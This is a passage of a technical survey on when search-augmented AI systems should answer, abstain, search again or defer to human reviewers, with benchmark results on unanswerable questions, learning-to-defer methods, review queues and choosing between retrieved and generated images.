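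The benchmark has 700 questions that can be answered from that copy and 300 that can't, because they are about facts from pages that editors created later. A language model wrote the questions, each of which opens with a short scene from a player's point of view. A second model checked them against the old copy, and the researchers reviewed the unanswerable ones by hand. The researchers also asked models the unanswerable questions without search, to see whether they already knew the answers. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its published training cutoff is earlier than all the new pages, so its right answers must have been guesses based on older rules of the game.

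One question describes a player on horseback and asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025. A search of the old copy returns pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. The benchmark sorts the responses into three types:

- **Abstention.** Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists.
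- **Premise denial.** Qwen3 32B, with its thinking mode on, stated that the item was not recognised in the game and would therefore give 0 points. It then offered the 7 points of golden horse armor instead.
- **Invention.** Llama 3.3 70B, answering without a search, stated that copper horse armor gives 8 points. With search results, it abstained.

Only abstention counts as correct. An old copy of a wiki can't show that an item doesn't exist today, so denying that it exists is unfounded, even if it can look cautious. A player who is holding the item will notice the mistake, but a program that uses the answer may not. A newsroom faces the same problem when it asks about last week's flood and the newest document in the collection is a month old. Answering "there was no flood" would be as unfounded as inventing a death toll.

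The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them with thinking both on and off, which made 40 configurations. These are the averages:

| | No search | One round | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

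One round of retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations, probably because the results help the model see what its sources don't cover. If a model is asked about a fifth kind of horse armor and the results list only four, it has evidence that the answer is missing. Models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so the improvement did not come from a general reluctance to answer.

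In the condition with extra rounds, the model read the first five passages and judged whether they were enough. If they weren't, it wrote up to five follow-up queries, and it could do this twice before answering. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

A question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature from a later update, shows how this can happen. After one round, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained. After further rounds, it found a page on the Magma Cube and replied that the Magma Cube is sometimes called a Sulfur Cube and comes in three sizes. Repeated searches for something missing from the collection tend to return the most similar thing it contains.

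The experiment can't isolate the cause, because extra rounds change the queries, add text and add a step of judging whether the evidence is sufficient. The amount of text seems to account for part of the effect. Among 11 models, retrieving ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%, and extra rounds lowered it to 44.9%. Improving the search by rewriting the queries and using a second model to put the most relevant passages first also lowered average abstention among 12 models, from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. Few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant, but abstention fell for all 12.

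Whether the extra rounds are worthwhile depends on how many requests have no answer. On the benchmark's mix, they added the equivalent of about 6 right answers among the 700 answerable questions and 30 failures among the 300 unanswerable ones. If only 50 of 1,000 requests were unanswerable, the same rates would give about 8 more right answers and 5 more failures. Questions about an ongoing flood are probably closer to the benchmark's mix, since many of the facts are not yet in any document.

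Larger models answered more accurately but were no better at abstaining. After training to abstain, a 3-billion-parameter model called Trust-Align correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Models given a stricter prompt, which told them to answer only from the context, declined 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of answerable ones. This comparison is harsh because each model received a single passage, which was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. A newspaper might still accept the extra refusals, since an answer from the model's memory leaves an editor with no source to check.

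Thakur and colleagues used a language model to sort the responses, and it matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses. A more important limit is that they never tested a prompt warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' sources. Adding this warning would be an easy way to try to reduce premise denial.

### Why other tests found less abstention

Two other studies found that retrieval makes models abstain less. When Joren and colleagues added context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the questions had answers and the context often supplied them, but many of the new answers were wrong.

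*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future (such as who won the 2030 World Cup), had a false premise (such as how many eggs tigers lay) or were too vague. Each model could run up to ten searches. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

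Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost an average of about 2.5 points, so the harm is modest for most of the models tested.

The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement with DeclineCraft. A careful reader can tell from the wording alone that nobody has won the 2030 World Cup, so a search adds little and may distract the model, but nothing in the wording shows that copper horse armor is missing from the sources. The amount of searching also matters. Xie and colleagues let the models decide when to stop, which is closer to DeclineCraft's extra rounds than to its single round. When they raised the limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19 searches, accuracy rose sharply with the first search and stopped improving at about seven, while correct abstention kept falling.

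Instructions can recover some of the lost abstention. The researchers tried telling models that abstaining was acceptable, showing them examples of abstaining, and asking them to first judge whether the question had an answer. Abstention rose by an average of 11.5 points across the three methods, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points.

### When sources disagree

A search may return three articles saying that the mayor took office in 2019 and one saying 2021. This contradiction makes the evidence insufficient under the definition of sufficient context, unless something in the articles resolves it. Models often answer even when the contradiction is unresolved.

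Xie and colleagues examined mixed evidence for their unanswerable questions. A language model sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer, which in this case were misleading, and those that suggested there was none, for example by expressing uncertainty or contradicting a claim. The table gives the range of abstention rates across six models:

| Retrieved documents | Abstained |
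|---|---|
| All seemed to support an answer | 16–20% |
| At least half seemed to support an answer | 36–57% |
| Most suggested there was no answer | 72–84% |
| All suggested there was no answer | 89–99% |

The models' behaviour roughly followed the balance of the documents. The comparison isn't controlled, because a plainly unanswerable question may also attract more documents that say so. When the researchers added ten artificial documents expressing doubt for each question, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search engine ranked those documents too low. Documents suggesting there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the results for unanswerable questions. People write about what they have found out much more often than about what remains unknown, so counting documents favours answering.

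Counting documents is also a poor way to resolve conflicting news reports. If ten websites copy a wrong death toll from one agency report, they count as one source, and a single later correction should outweigh all of them.

Retrieved documents can also conflict with the model's memory. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that replaced the answer in a retrieved passage with a false one. The model tended strongly to copy the false answer. A rule that always prefers the passage will repeat its mistakes, while a rule that always prefers memory will miss facts that changed after the model's training ended, such as a town's election of a new mayor.

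A router could handle disagreements with a fixed procedure:

1. Check whether both claims could be true. The mayor may have taken office in 2019 and won re-election in 2021, or two towns may have mayors with the same name.
2. Group the documents that copy one another and count each group once.
3. Prefer the record closest to the fact, such as the town's election results, and for changing facts prefer the latest date.
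4. If the conflict remains, report both claims with their sources or pass the request to a person.

The model's memory should not count as evidence at the third step, because it carries no date and nobody can inspect where it came from. The system can still use it to detect possible errors, by having the model answer once without the passages and once with them, and running one more targeted search if the answers differ. This would flag cases like the 10% of PopQA questions on which retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one. It would miss an error that the memory and the passage share.

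### Whether to search every time

There is a strong case for dropping the search gate and having the router search for every factual request. Search-R1, which searched every time, was more accurate than every selective method that Lin and colleagues tested. Searching can help even with facts that were in the training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and gave them either new text to search or text they had already trained on. Searching the old text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new text, although very large models may gain less.

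A search is also cheap compared with the harm a serious error can do. Google charged $35 per 1,000 requests in 2024, or 3.5 cents per search. The model also has to read the results, which Xie and colleagues include in their measure of cost per correct response. They add the tokens the model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search, then divide the total by the number of correct responses. On average, allowing searches doubled this measure, from 382 to 765. The difference is trivial for a front-page claim but would matter to a service that handles millions of casual requests.

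Noisy sources are a more serious objection. When models searched a messy collection of web pages instead of current Wikipedia, correct responses cost 3.6 times as much because the models kept searching, and accuracy fell slightly. Lin and colleagues add that each search can expose a system to malicious pages or leak private information in the query. For example, a reporter's question about an unpublished accusation against a councillor should probably not go to an outside search engine.

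False assurance is harder to measure. The drop in abstention that Joren and colleagues observed suggests that simply having context makes models more likely to answer, and a citation probably makes readers more likely to trust the answer. A link shows that the system found a page, but a reader has to open it to see whether it supports the claim. An evidence gate can do part of that checking, but it can't detect whether the page itself is accurate.

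These objections apply mainly to careless or repeated searching. They give little reason to skip the first search when a false claim would do harm. For such requests, the router should search once by default and run the evidence gate as a separate program. It should search again only for a specific missing fact, such as the date of an election. If that search finds only the neighbouring town's election, the system should abstain or ask a person.

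## Learning when to hand a request to a human

A person who receives a difficult request may do no better than the model. The earlier cost comparison used a fixed fee of 5 and error rate of 1% for human review, but a real reviewer's error rate depends on the request. A picture editor may recognise every local politician but fail to spot a carefully altered photograph. Learning to defer trains a system to predict, for each request, whether a particular expert would do better than the model.

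### Comparing the model with the expert

Chow's rule compares the model's expected error with a fixed cost of abstaining. Learning to defer replaces that fixed cost with the expert's own expected error plus the expert's fee. In this invented example, a wrong answer costs 100 and the editor's time costs 5:

| Request | Model wrong | Editor wrong | Cost of keeping it | Cost of deferring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
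| Name the councillor in this photograph | 40% | 2% | 40 | 7 |
| Say whether someone altered this photograph | 40% | 45% | 40 | 50 |

The model is equally unsure about both requests, so an abstention rule treats them alike. A deferral rule sends the first to the editor and leaves the second with the model, because the editor would probably do worse on that one. If the penalty for declining is 10, as before, the router should decline the second request instead, but the basic version of learning to defer doesn't include that option.

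Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the goal as a single loss for the whole system. Let *f* be the model and *g* the deferral rule, where *g*(*x*) is 0 if the model keeps request *x* and 1 if the expert gets it. With *y* for the right answer and *m* for the expert's answer, the loss is

E[ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · 1{*g*(*x*) = 0} + ℓₑ(*m*, *y*) · 1{*g*(*x*) = 1} ].

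E is the average over requests, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each request therefore adds either the model's loss or the expert's. If both losses count errors, the best rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer. If ℓₑ is constant, the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

The deferral rule lacks information that only the expert has, so it has to learn from past cases which kinds of request that information helps with. Each training record therefore needs the request, the correct answer and the expert's answer.

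### A loss that training can use

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that lower the loss. A loss that counts errors gives these steps no direction, because it usually stays the same when the weights change slightly and jumps when a decision flips. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues add in their 2026 survey, *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, that finding the exact minimum of such a loss is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum should lead to the same decisions.

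Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A classifier that chooses among *K* answers gets *K* + 1 outputs, which the network converts into positive shares that add up to 1. If *s*(*y*) is the share of the right answer and *s*(defer) the share of deferral, the loss on one training record is

−log *s*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *s*(defer).

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the right answer's share rises. The second term falls as the share of deferral rises, but it applies only if the expert got this record right. Otherwise, the loss trains the model only to predict the right answer.

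A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with no limit on data or on the functions the model can represent, gives the same decisions as minimising the true loss. At this surrogate's minimum, if the expert is right with probability *e*, each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + *e*, and deferral's share is *e* divided by 1 + *e*. Dividing the probabilities by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the system defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the most likely answer, as it would if it minimised the true loss. For example, if the most likely answer has a probability of 0.6 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.6/1.9 ≈ 0.32 and 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47, so the system defers.

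Consistency does not guarantee good decisions, because real models have limited capacity and limited data. It does rule out one kind of failure, in which more data would only reinforce the wrong choice.

### Training the model and the rule together

A simpler approach starts from a finished model. The developer trains a second model to predict when the expert is right, and the system hands a request to the expert when the second model's confidence in the expert is higher than the first model's confidence in its own answer. This method is also consistent, but the first model learns without taking the expert into account, so it may use its capacity on cases that the expert could handle.

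Suppose an editor recognises every politician but no footballers, and the newsroom has a face-recognition model too small to learn both groups well. A model trained alone will divide its capacity between the two groups and may do badly on each. If the newsroom trains the model and the deferral rule together, the model can specialise in footballers while the rule sends politicians to the editor. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations of this kind of situation with very simple models, and joint training raised the accuracy of the whole system by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

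The advantage was smaller with neural networks and plentiful data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Joint training beat the separate method by about 1 point on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert on five of the classes, joint training reached 70.1% and the separate method reached 62.3%, partly because joint training has to train one network instead of two.

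A more realistic test drew the expert's answers from labels that real people had given to the same photographs. This simulated annotator was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the system was 96.3% accurate and sent 48% of the images to the annotator, while with the separate method it was 95.1% accurate and sent 21%. Joint training therefore used about 23 extra reviews for each error it avoided. If each review cost 5, the extra accuracy would be worth paying for only if an error cost more than about 116. The experiment charged nothing for reviews, so training did not penalise sending images to the annotator.

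An operator using a commercial image generator can't retrain it, so the deferral rule has to work with the finished model. The rule's training record would contain a judgment of whether the picture met the fidelity requirement, since a portrait isn't one of *K* possible answers.

Deferral can also make a system less fair, even if the expert is fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier for offensive tweets that wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than others, with a gap of 0.226 between the two rates. They paired it with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. The gap for the whole system rose to 0.449 with the separate method, and joint training was not significantly better. An operator who routes pictures of real people therefore has to compare the whole system's error rates between groups.

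### Choosing who decides and what they are given

The expert's error rate also depends on what information the expert can see. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a router to choose jointly who handles a request and what extra information to obtain for them. They call this learning to defer with advice.

With one generator, one person and one search, the router has four options. Suppose a community newsletter wants a portrait of the mayor and a wrong face would cost 20. A search costs 0.5 and the person's time costs 5. The error rates are invented:

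| | Without retrieved photographs | With retrieved photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 60% wrong, total cost 12.0 | 10% wrong, total cost 2.5 |
| Human | 8% wrong, total cost 6.6 | 1% wrong, total cost 5.7 |

The optimal rule finds the option with the lowest figure in each row, then picks the lower of the two. Here it selects the generator with photographs, at 2.5. A router that first compared the unaided figures for the generator and the human would choose the human and then add photographs, at 5.7. The photographs help the generator more, reducing its expected loss by 10 and the human's by only 1.4. Once the penalty for a wrong face exceeds about 56, the human with photographs becomes the best choice.

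Showing a source unchanged and declining the request would be two more options to compare in the same way. The rule also chooses an option before the search runs. If the search returns photographs of someone else, the evidence gate has to send the request back for a second decision, which the theory doesn't cover.

A natural way to train such a router would be to give it one score for choosing who decides and another for choosing the advice, and to multiply the two losses. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can fail even with perfect knowledge of the costs. Let one expert cost 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and let another cost 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice, at 0.10. But with exponential losses, the router in effect scores an expert whose two costs are *u* and *v* by

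min over *t* of (*u*e^−*t* + *v*e^*t*) = 2√(*uv*).

The first expert scores 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 and the second scores 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40, so the router picks the second and incurs twice the necessary cost. The expensive advice raises the first expert's score even though nobody would buy it. In a newsroom, the router could send requests for dragon drawings to a person because irrelevant reference pictures would spoil the generator's drawings, even though the generator draws dragons well without them.

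Scoring every combination of expert and advice as a separate action avoids this failure, but it can use the training data inefficiently. The researchers' method takes one expert without advice as a reference, since its result is available for every training record. It then learns how often each other combination fails when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. Suppose a combination fails on 10% of the requests the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20% of requests like the current one, the combination's expected error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The router adds each combination's fees to its expected error rate and chooses the combination with the lowest total.

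The researchers tested the method on FEVER, a set of claims that a system has to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The router could pay for the top one, three or five passages from a search, or for five passages from a reworded query. These are the average losses, which add fees to the error rate:

| Price of advice | No advice available | Every combination scored separately | Reference method |
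|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.627 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| 2 times the base price | 0.627 | 0.584 | 0.576 |
| 10 times the base price | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.619 |

At twice the base price, the option of buying advice lowered the loss by 0.043, and the better training method lowered it by another 0.008. Judging by the fees, the system was still wrong on roughly half the claims. The researchers used the evaluation data to decide when to stop training, so all the results are probably slightly too good.

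The three "experts" in this test were language models, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with people. A developer can run a model on the same claim with and without each set of passages, but an editor who has already judged a portrait can't forget that judgment before looking at the reference photographs. Paying editors to judge every training example unaided would also be expensive. The researchers offer a partial remedy for the cost, which is to buy fewer sources per claim and cover more claims. On FEVER, this gave a lower average loss at all eight budgets they tried that were too small to buy every source for every claim.

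### When reviewers are busy

A fixed fee for human review makes sense only while somebody is free to do it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model reviewers as a queue of limited length. Sending a request to the queue incurs the fee for reviewing it and also delays the requests that come later. The sum of the two is the marginal cost of review, *M*. By Chow's rule, with *M* in place of the cost of abstaining, the system should defer an answer that has a probability *p* of being right when

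*p* < 1 − *M*/*L*, where *L* is the cost of an error.

With an error cost of 100 and a marginal cost of 8, the system defers every answer that is less than 92% likely to be right. If a backlog raises the marginal cost to 20, it defers only answers that are less than 80% likely to be right. An answer with an 85% chance of being right would therefore normally go to a person, but during the backlog it would go straight to the reader.

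This is efficient on average, but it is dangerous for a subject like last week's flood. The event brings in many requests at once, so the backlog grows and the threshold falls just when the model's information is poorest. Setting a separate error cost for each request, which the researchers' model doesn't do, would protect the most sensitive ones:

| Cost of an error | Threshold when *M* = 8 | Threshold when *M* = 20 |
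|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.992 | 0.98 |

A front-page claim with an error penalty of 1,000 still goes to a person in almost every case, while less important requests lose their places in the queue.

When the queue is full, Saketos and colleagues' system has to release the model's answer, however unreliable it is. Adding the option to decline fixes this. If the penalty is 10 for declining and 100 for an error, the system should never release an answer that is less than 90% likely to be right, whatever the backlog. It would review the 85% answer when *M* is 8 and decline it when *M* is 20. An operator could also reserve some reviewer time for sensitive requests, or hold them until a reviewer is free.

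The model also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get a share *e* of deferred requests wrong, the threshold becomes 1 − *M*/*L* − *e*. An error rate of 5% would lower the two thresholds in the first example from 0.92 and 0.80 to 0.87 and 0.75. The error rate may also rise with the backlog if reviewers rush. On a very busy day, deferring a sensitive request could then be worse than declining it.

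### Learning only from the cases people check

The threshold is useful only if the system estimates *p* well, and it has to learn to do so from the reviewers. It gets no feedback on whether the answers it releases are right. It gets a label only for a request it defers, and only after that request has waited in the review queue.

Overconfidence is hard to correct when the system receives labels only for the answers it defers to reviewers. Suppose answers in one confidence band are right 70% of the time, but the first five that reviewers check are all right, which has a probability of about 17%. The system estimates an accuracy of 100%, stops deferring answers in that band and never receives the labels that would reveal the mistake. If the estimate is too low, the system keeps deferring answers and collects the labels needed to correct it.

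Saketos and colleagues therefore make their algorithm, KL-PBD, act on a pessimistic estimate. For each confidence band, it uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. If all *N* reviews in a band were right and the system expects *T* requests in total, this estimate is

exp(−(log *T* + log log *T*)/*N*).

For 100,000 requests, five right answers out of five give an estimate of only 0.06. The system would release answers in that band only after 168 right answers in a row if the threshold stayed at 0.92, or 63 if it were 0.80. The early reviews are needed to avoid the trap, and the algorithm adjusts how many it requests according to the backlog.

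The researchers tested the algorithm with small Qwen models on school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. This measure was almost useless on the medical questions. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the probability of a correct answer had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning algorithm, a less cautious version of KL-PBD. A version that used the plain average of past reviews fell into the overconfidence trap.

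In these tests, the penalty for an error was only four times the penalty for a review. With those penalties and that reviewing speed, even the ideal policy would release any answer with more than a 69% chance of being right, so the results provide little evidence about front-page claims.

Pessimism about the model doesn't protect against reviewers' mistakes. If an editor checks the mayor's first year in office against the same wrong article the model learned from, the review confirms the error and raises the model's estimated accuracy. The method also assumes accuracy stays constant. Once a band clears the threshold, the system may stop collecting labels for it, and would then not detect if a new version of the model did worse. Random audits of released answers would supply the missing labels.

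Limited feedback can also make a system give up on a useful expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) considers experts with predictable errors, such as a weather model that forecasts every day's temperature too high. The forecasts become useful once the system learns how much to subtract. Until then, even the corrected forecasts look bad, and if the system stops consulting the model, it never finishes learning the correction. The paper's algorithm takes into account that its correction is unfinished and favours experts who might still prove valuable. A newsroom could apply the same approach to a correspondent who always overestimates the depth of floodwater. The method works for numbers but has no obvious equivalent for errors such as a wrong face.

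### How people behave when a system defers to them

All these methods treat the expert's answer to a given request as fixed. Developers usually collect answers from experts who have no contact with the system, then calculate how a team would have performed. Experiments with real teams show that the message accompanying a request changes the expert's answer.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI system had deferred, chosen so that the AI was right about exactly half. Some photographs came with the AI's prediction, some with a note that the AI had deferred, some with both and some with neither.

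People were most accurate with the note alone, at 61.9%, compared with 58.4% with no message. The researchers suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult picture, so they concentrated harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Compared with no message, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People followed the prediction most when they were least sure of their own judgment.

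The experiment also supports Punzi and colleagues' concern that rejected cases may be as hard for people as for the machine. Without seeing the AI's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. A system that defers whenever it is unsure can therefore send people the cases where they can help least. Bondi and colleagues warn that the effects of the messages may not carry over to other tasks or to more expert reviewers.

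In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on 45 real cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI system gave a separate prediction for each condition. On the decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time. When they saw its wrong predictions, their accuracy fell to 50%.

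Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading predictions. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than they did without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their work before. Although every clinician in the group had first confirmed that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the condition, some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

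The same thing could happen if a router checks a flood photograph one claim at a time. Suppose it reports that the town and the date match, but leaves an editor to decide whether someone altered the picture. After seeing two confirmations, the editor may look less hard for alterations than if the router had reported nothing. The screen should mark the third claim as unchecked and require the editor to resolve it.

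The mix of deferred cases affects people too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that common deferral methods send people a disproportionate number of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the cases with a collapsed lung.

The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People given a very lopsided set were less accurate on the more common type than people given a balanced set, whichever type was more common. The likeliest explanation, which comes from an exploratory analysis, is that they expected a mixture and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer.

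A picture editor who receives nothing but fakes might start passing some of them for the same reason. Conversely, airport screeners and radiologists miss more targets when targets are very rare. An operator can tell reviewers roughly what mix to expect and add some ordinary cases to a lopsided queue, though each added case takes reviewing time.

### What the reviewer needs to see

These experiments support telling reviewers that the system deferred, but not showing them its guess. For the mayor's first year in office, the screen should show the question, the intended use and the town's election records with their dates, but not the model's answer, "2019". After the reviewer enters a year, the system compares it with the model's answer. If they differ, the reviewer can check again.

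Withholding the system's guess from a reviewer is harder with pictures, because the reviewer can't approve a generated portrait without looking at it. But before the system reveals the portrait, it can show dated photographs of the mayor and ask which features matter. It should also list the claims that must be true for the picture's intended use, so that the reviewer of a satirical cartoon checks its claim about the budget vote and ignores the paper boat.

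If the system passes on only the request, the reviewer gets no help with a case that was difficult for the model. Retrieved sources give some help without suggesting a verdict, which is one reason to choose the expert and the sources together. Reviewers also need enough time to use the sources and a "can't tell" option. Without that option, the system records a reviewer's guess as a correct label.

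The router's estimate of human error should come from deferred requests, judged on the screen reviewers will use. In Bondi and colleagues' data, individual volunteers who had labelled the Serengeti photographs earlier were right 96.1% of the time, while the participants who received the deferred photographs were right 61.9% of the time, even with the best message. The people and the mix of pictures differed, so deferral doesn't explain the whole gap. But with an error cost of 100 and a review fee of 5, a router using the old labels would estimate the cost of a review at 8.9, when it was actually 43.1. If declining costs 10, that router would send people requests it should have declined.

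## Choosing between a real image and a generated one

Human review is slow and expensive, so software has to handle most requests for pictures. When a search finds a photograph, the router can show it, pass it to the generator as a reference, or have the generator work without it. Early research systems chose between a retrieved picture and a generated one, while most newer ones search for references and then always generate a picture.

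### Choosing the picture that fits the prompt

*Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov, 2023) presents GILL, an early system that chooses between a real image and a generated one. GILL connects a language model to Stable Diffusion and to a collection of about 3.3 million captioned pictures. When a conversation calls for a picture, GILL either retrieves the closest match from the collection or generates a new one. Deciding before generating saves time, because retrieval adds less than a thousandth of a second and generation adds about 3.5 seconds.

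To build a dataset for this decision, the researchers took 1,632 prompts from a standard test set for image generators. For each prompt, they generated one picture with Stable Diffusion and retrieved another with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors. Five annotators chose the picture that was more relevant to the prompt, without knowing which one was generated. The researchers kept the roughly 900 prompts on which at least four of the five agreed, and used about 600 for training and 300 for testing. For example, a prompt for the geyser Old Faithful got the label "retrieve", while one for a statue of the god Anubis in aviator goggles, flying over a city on Mars, got "generate".

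The trained classifier is a weighted sum of the language model's activations and the similarity between the prompt and its best match in the collection. A simpler rule uses only the similarity and retrieves if it exceeds a threshold. The researchers compared them by F1, which combines the share of a method's decisions for a label that are right with the share of that label's cases it finds. The published figures appear to average F1 over the two labels:

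| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 0.267 |
| Always generate | 0.389 |
| Random choice | 0.451 |
| Trained classifier, default threshold | 0.547 |
| Similarity rule, best threshold | 0.559 |
| Humans | 0.851 |

The classifier closed only about a quarter of the gap between random choice and human performance. The similarity rule did slightly better at its best threshold, but the researchers found that threshold using the test prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule scored 0.261. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had removed the prompts on which annotators disagreed.

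The larger problem for a fidelity router is that the labels record which picture fitted the prompt better, not which was true. Suppose the prompt is "the mayor outside the town hall" and the collection has no photograph of her. CLIP might retrieve a blurred picture of some other official, while Stable Diffusion draws a sharp picture of an invented woman outside a plausible town hall. Annotators would probably prefer the generated picture, and GILL would learn to generate in such cases, although both pictures show the wrong person. Koh and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels depend somewhat on the models. A better generator would win more of these comparisons, but a newspaper would still need a picture of the real mayor.

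### Comparing both pictures

*TIGeR* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024), published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, chooses between a generated picture and a retrieved one after obtaining both. Its model represents a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, so it can generate a picture much as a language model generates a sentence. It generates one sequence freely to create a new picture. In parallel, it searches a database by generating sequences that must each match a picture stored there.

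For a prompt *X* and a picture *Y*, the system then computes log *p*(*X* | *Y*), which measures how probable the prompt is as a description of the picture. It shows whichever picture scores higher. The more obvious score, log *p*(*Y* | *X*), works poorly because the model assigns some pictures a high probability whatever the prompt. When the researchers ranked a standard set of photographs by that score, one model put the right photograph first for 3.5% of captions and another for 0.02%, no better than chance. With log *p*(*X* | *Y*), both models put the right photograph first for about 50% of captions.

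The choice of score can determine whether the retrieved picture or the generated one is chosen. With a model called LaVIT and the same retrieved pictures, a corrected version of the forward score selected the retrieved picture for 1.4% of prompts, while the reversed score selected it for 56.3%.

The benchmark has 6,000 prompts, half creative and half factual, and the database contained the right picture for every factual prompt. The researchers report how often the LaVIT version showed a retrieved picture and how often its search ranked the right one first. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the smallest possible share of prompts for which it showed a wrong retrieved picture:

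| Topic | Showed a retrieved picture | Ranked the right one first | Showed a wrong one, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | 99.8% | 87.2% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia subjects | 84.0% | 59.4% | 24.6% |
| Landmarks | 88.6% | 51.6% | 37.0% |
| News | 82.0% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
| Plants and animals | 80.6% | 34.6% | 46.0% |
| Food | 87.6% | 23.0% | 64.6% |

Here, any picture other than the one paired with the prompt counts as wrong. This standard is too strict for food, because another photograph of a similar dish might be acceptable. It is more reasonable for news, since a caption usually describes a particular event. For at least 40% of news prompts, the system showed a real photograph that belonged to a different caption.

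A better search would remove many of these errors. A plain CLIP search scored 91 for news on a scale of similarity to the right picture, while the LaVIT version scored 57. The comparison is biased towards CLIP, because Qu and colleagues had used CLIP to discard photographs that matched their captions poorly, but the gap is still large.

Better search would not fix the way TIGeR chooses, which has the same weakness as GILL's. Its score measures how well a picture fits the words, and neither system's choice depends on what the picture is for. A photograph of a flood in another county could score as high as one of the right flood, and a generated picture with clearer shop fronts could score higher still.

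### Searching before generating

In newer designs, a language model with search tools looks up facts and pictures and passes them to the generator. SearchGen, which Wang and colleagues built alongside their benchmark of rare subjects, does this in three steps they call gate, filter and integrate.

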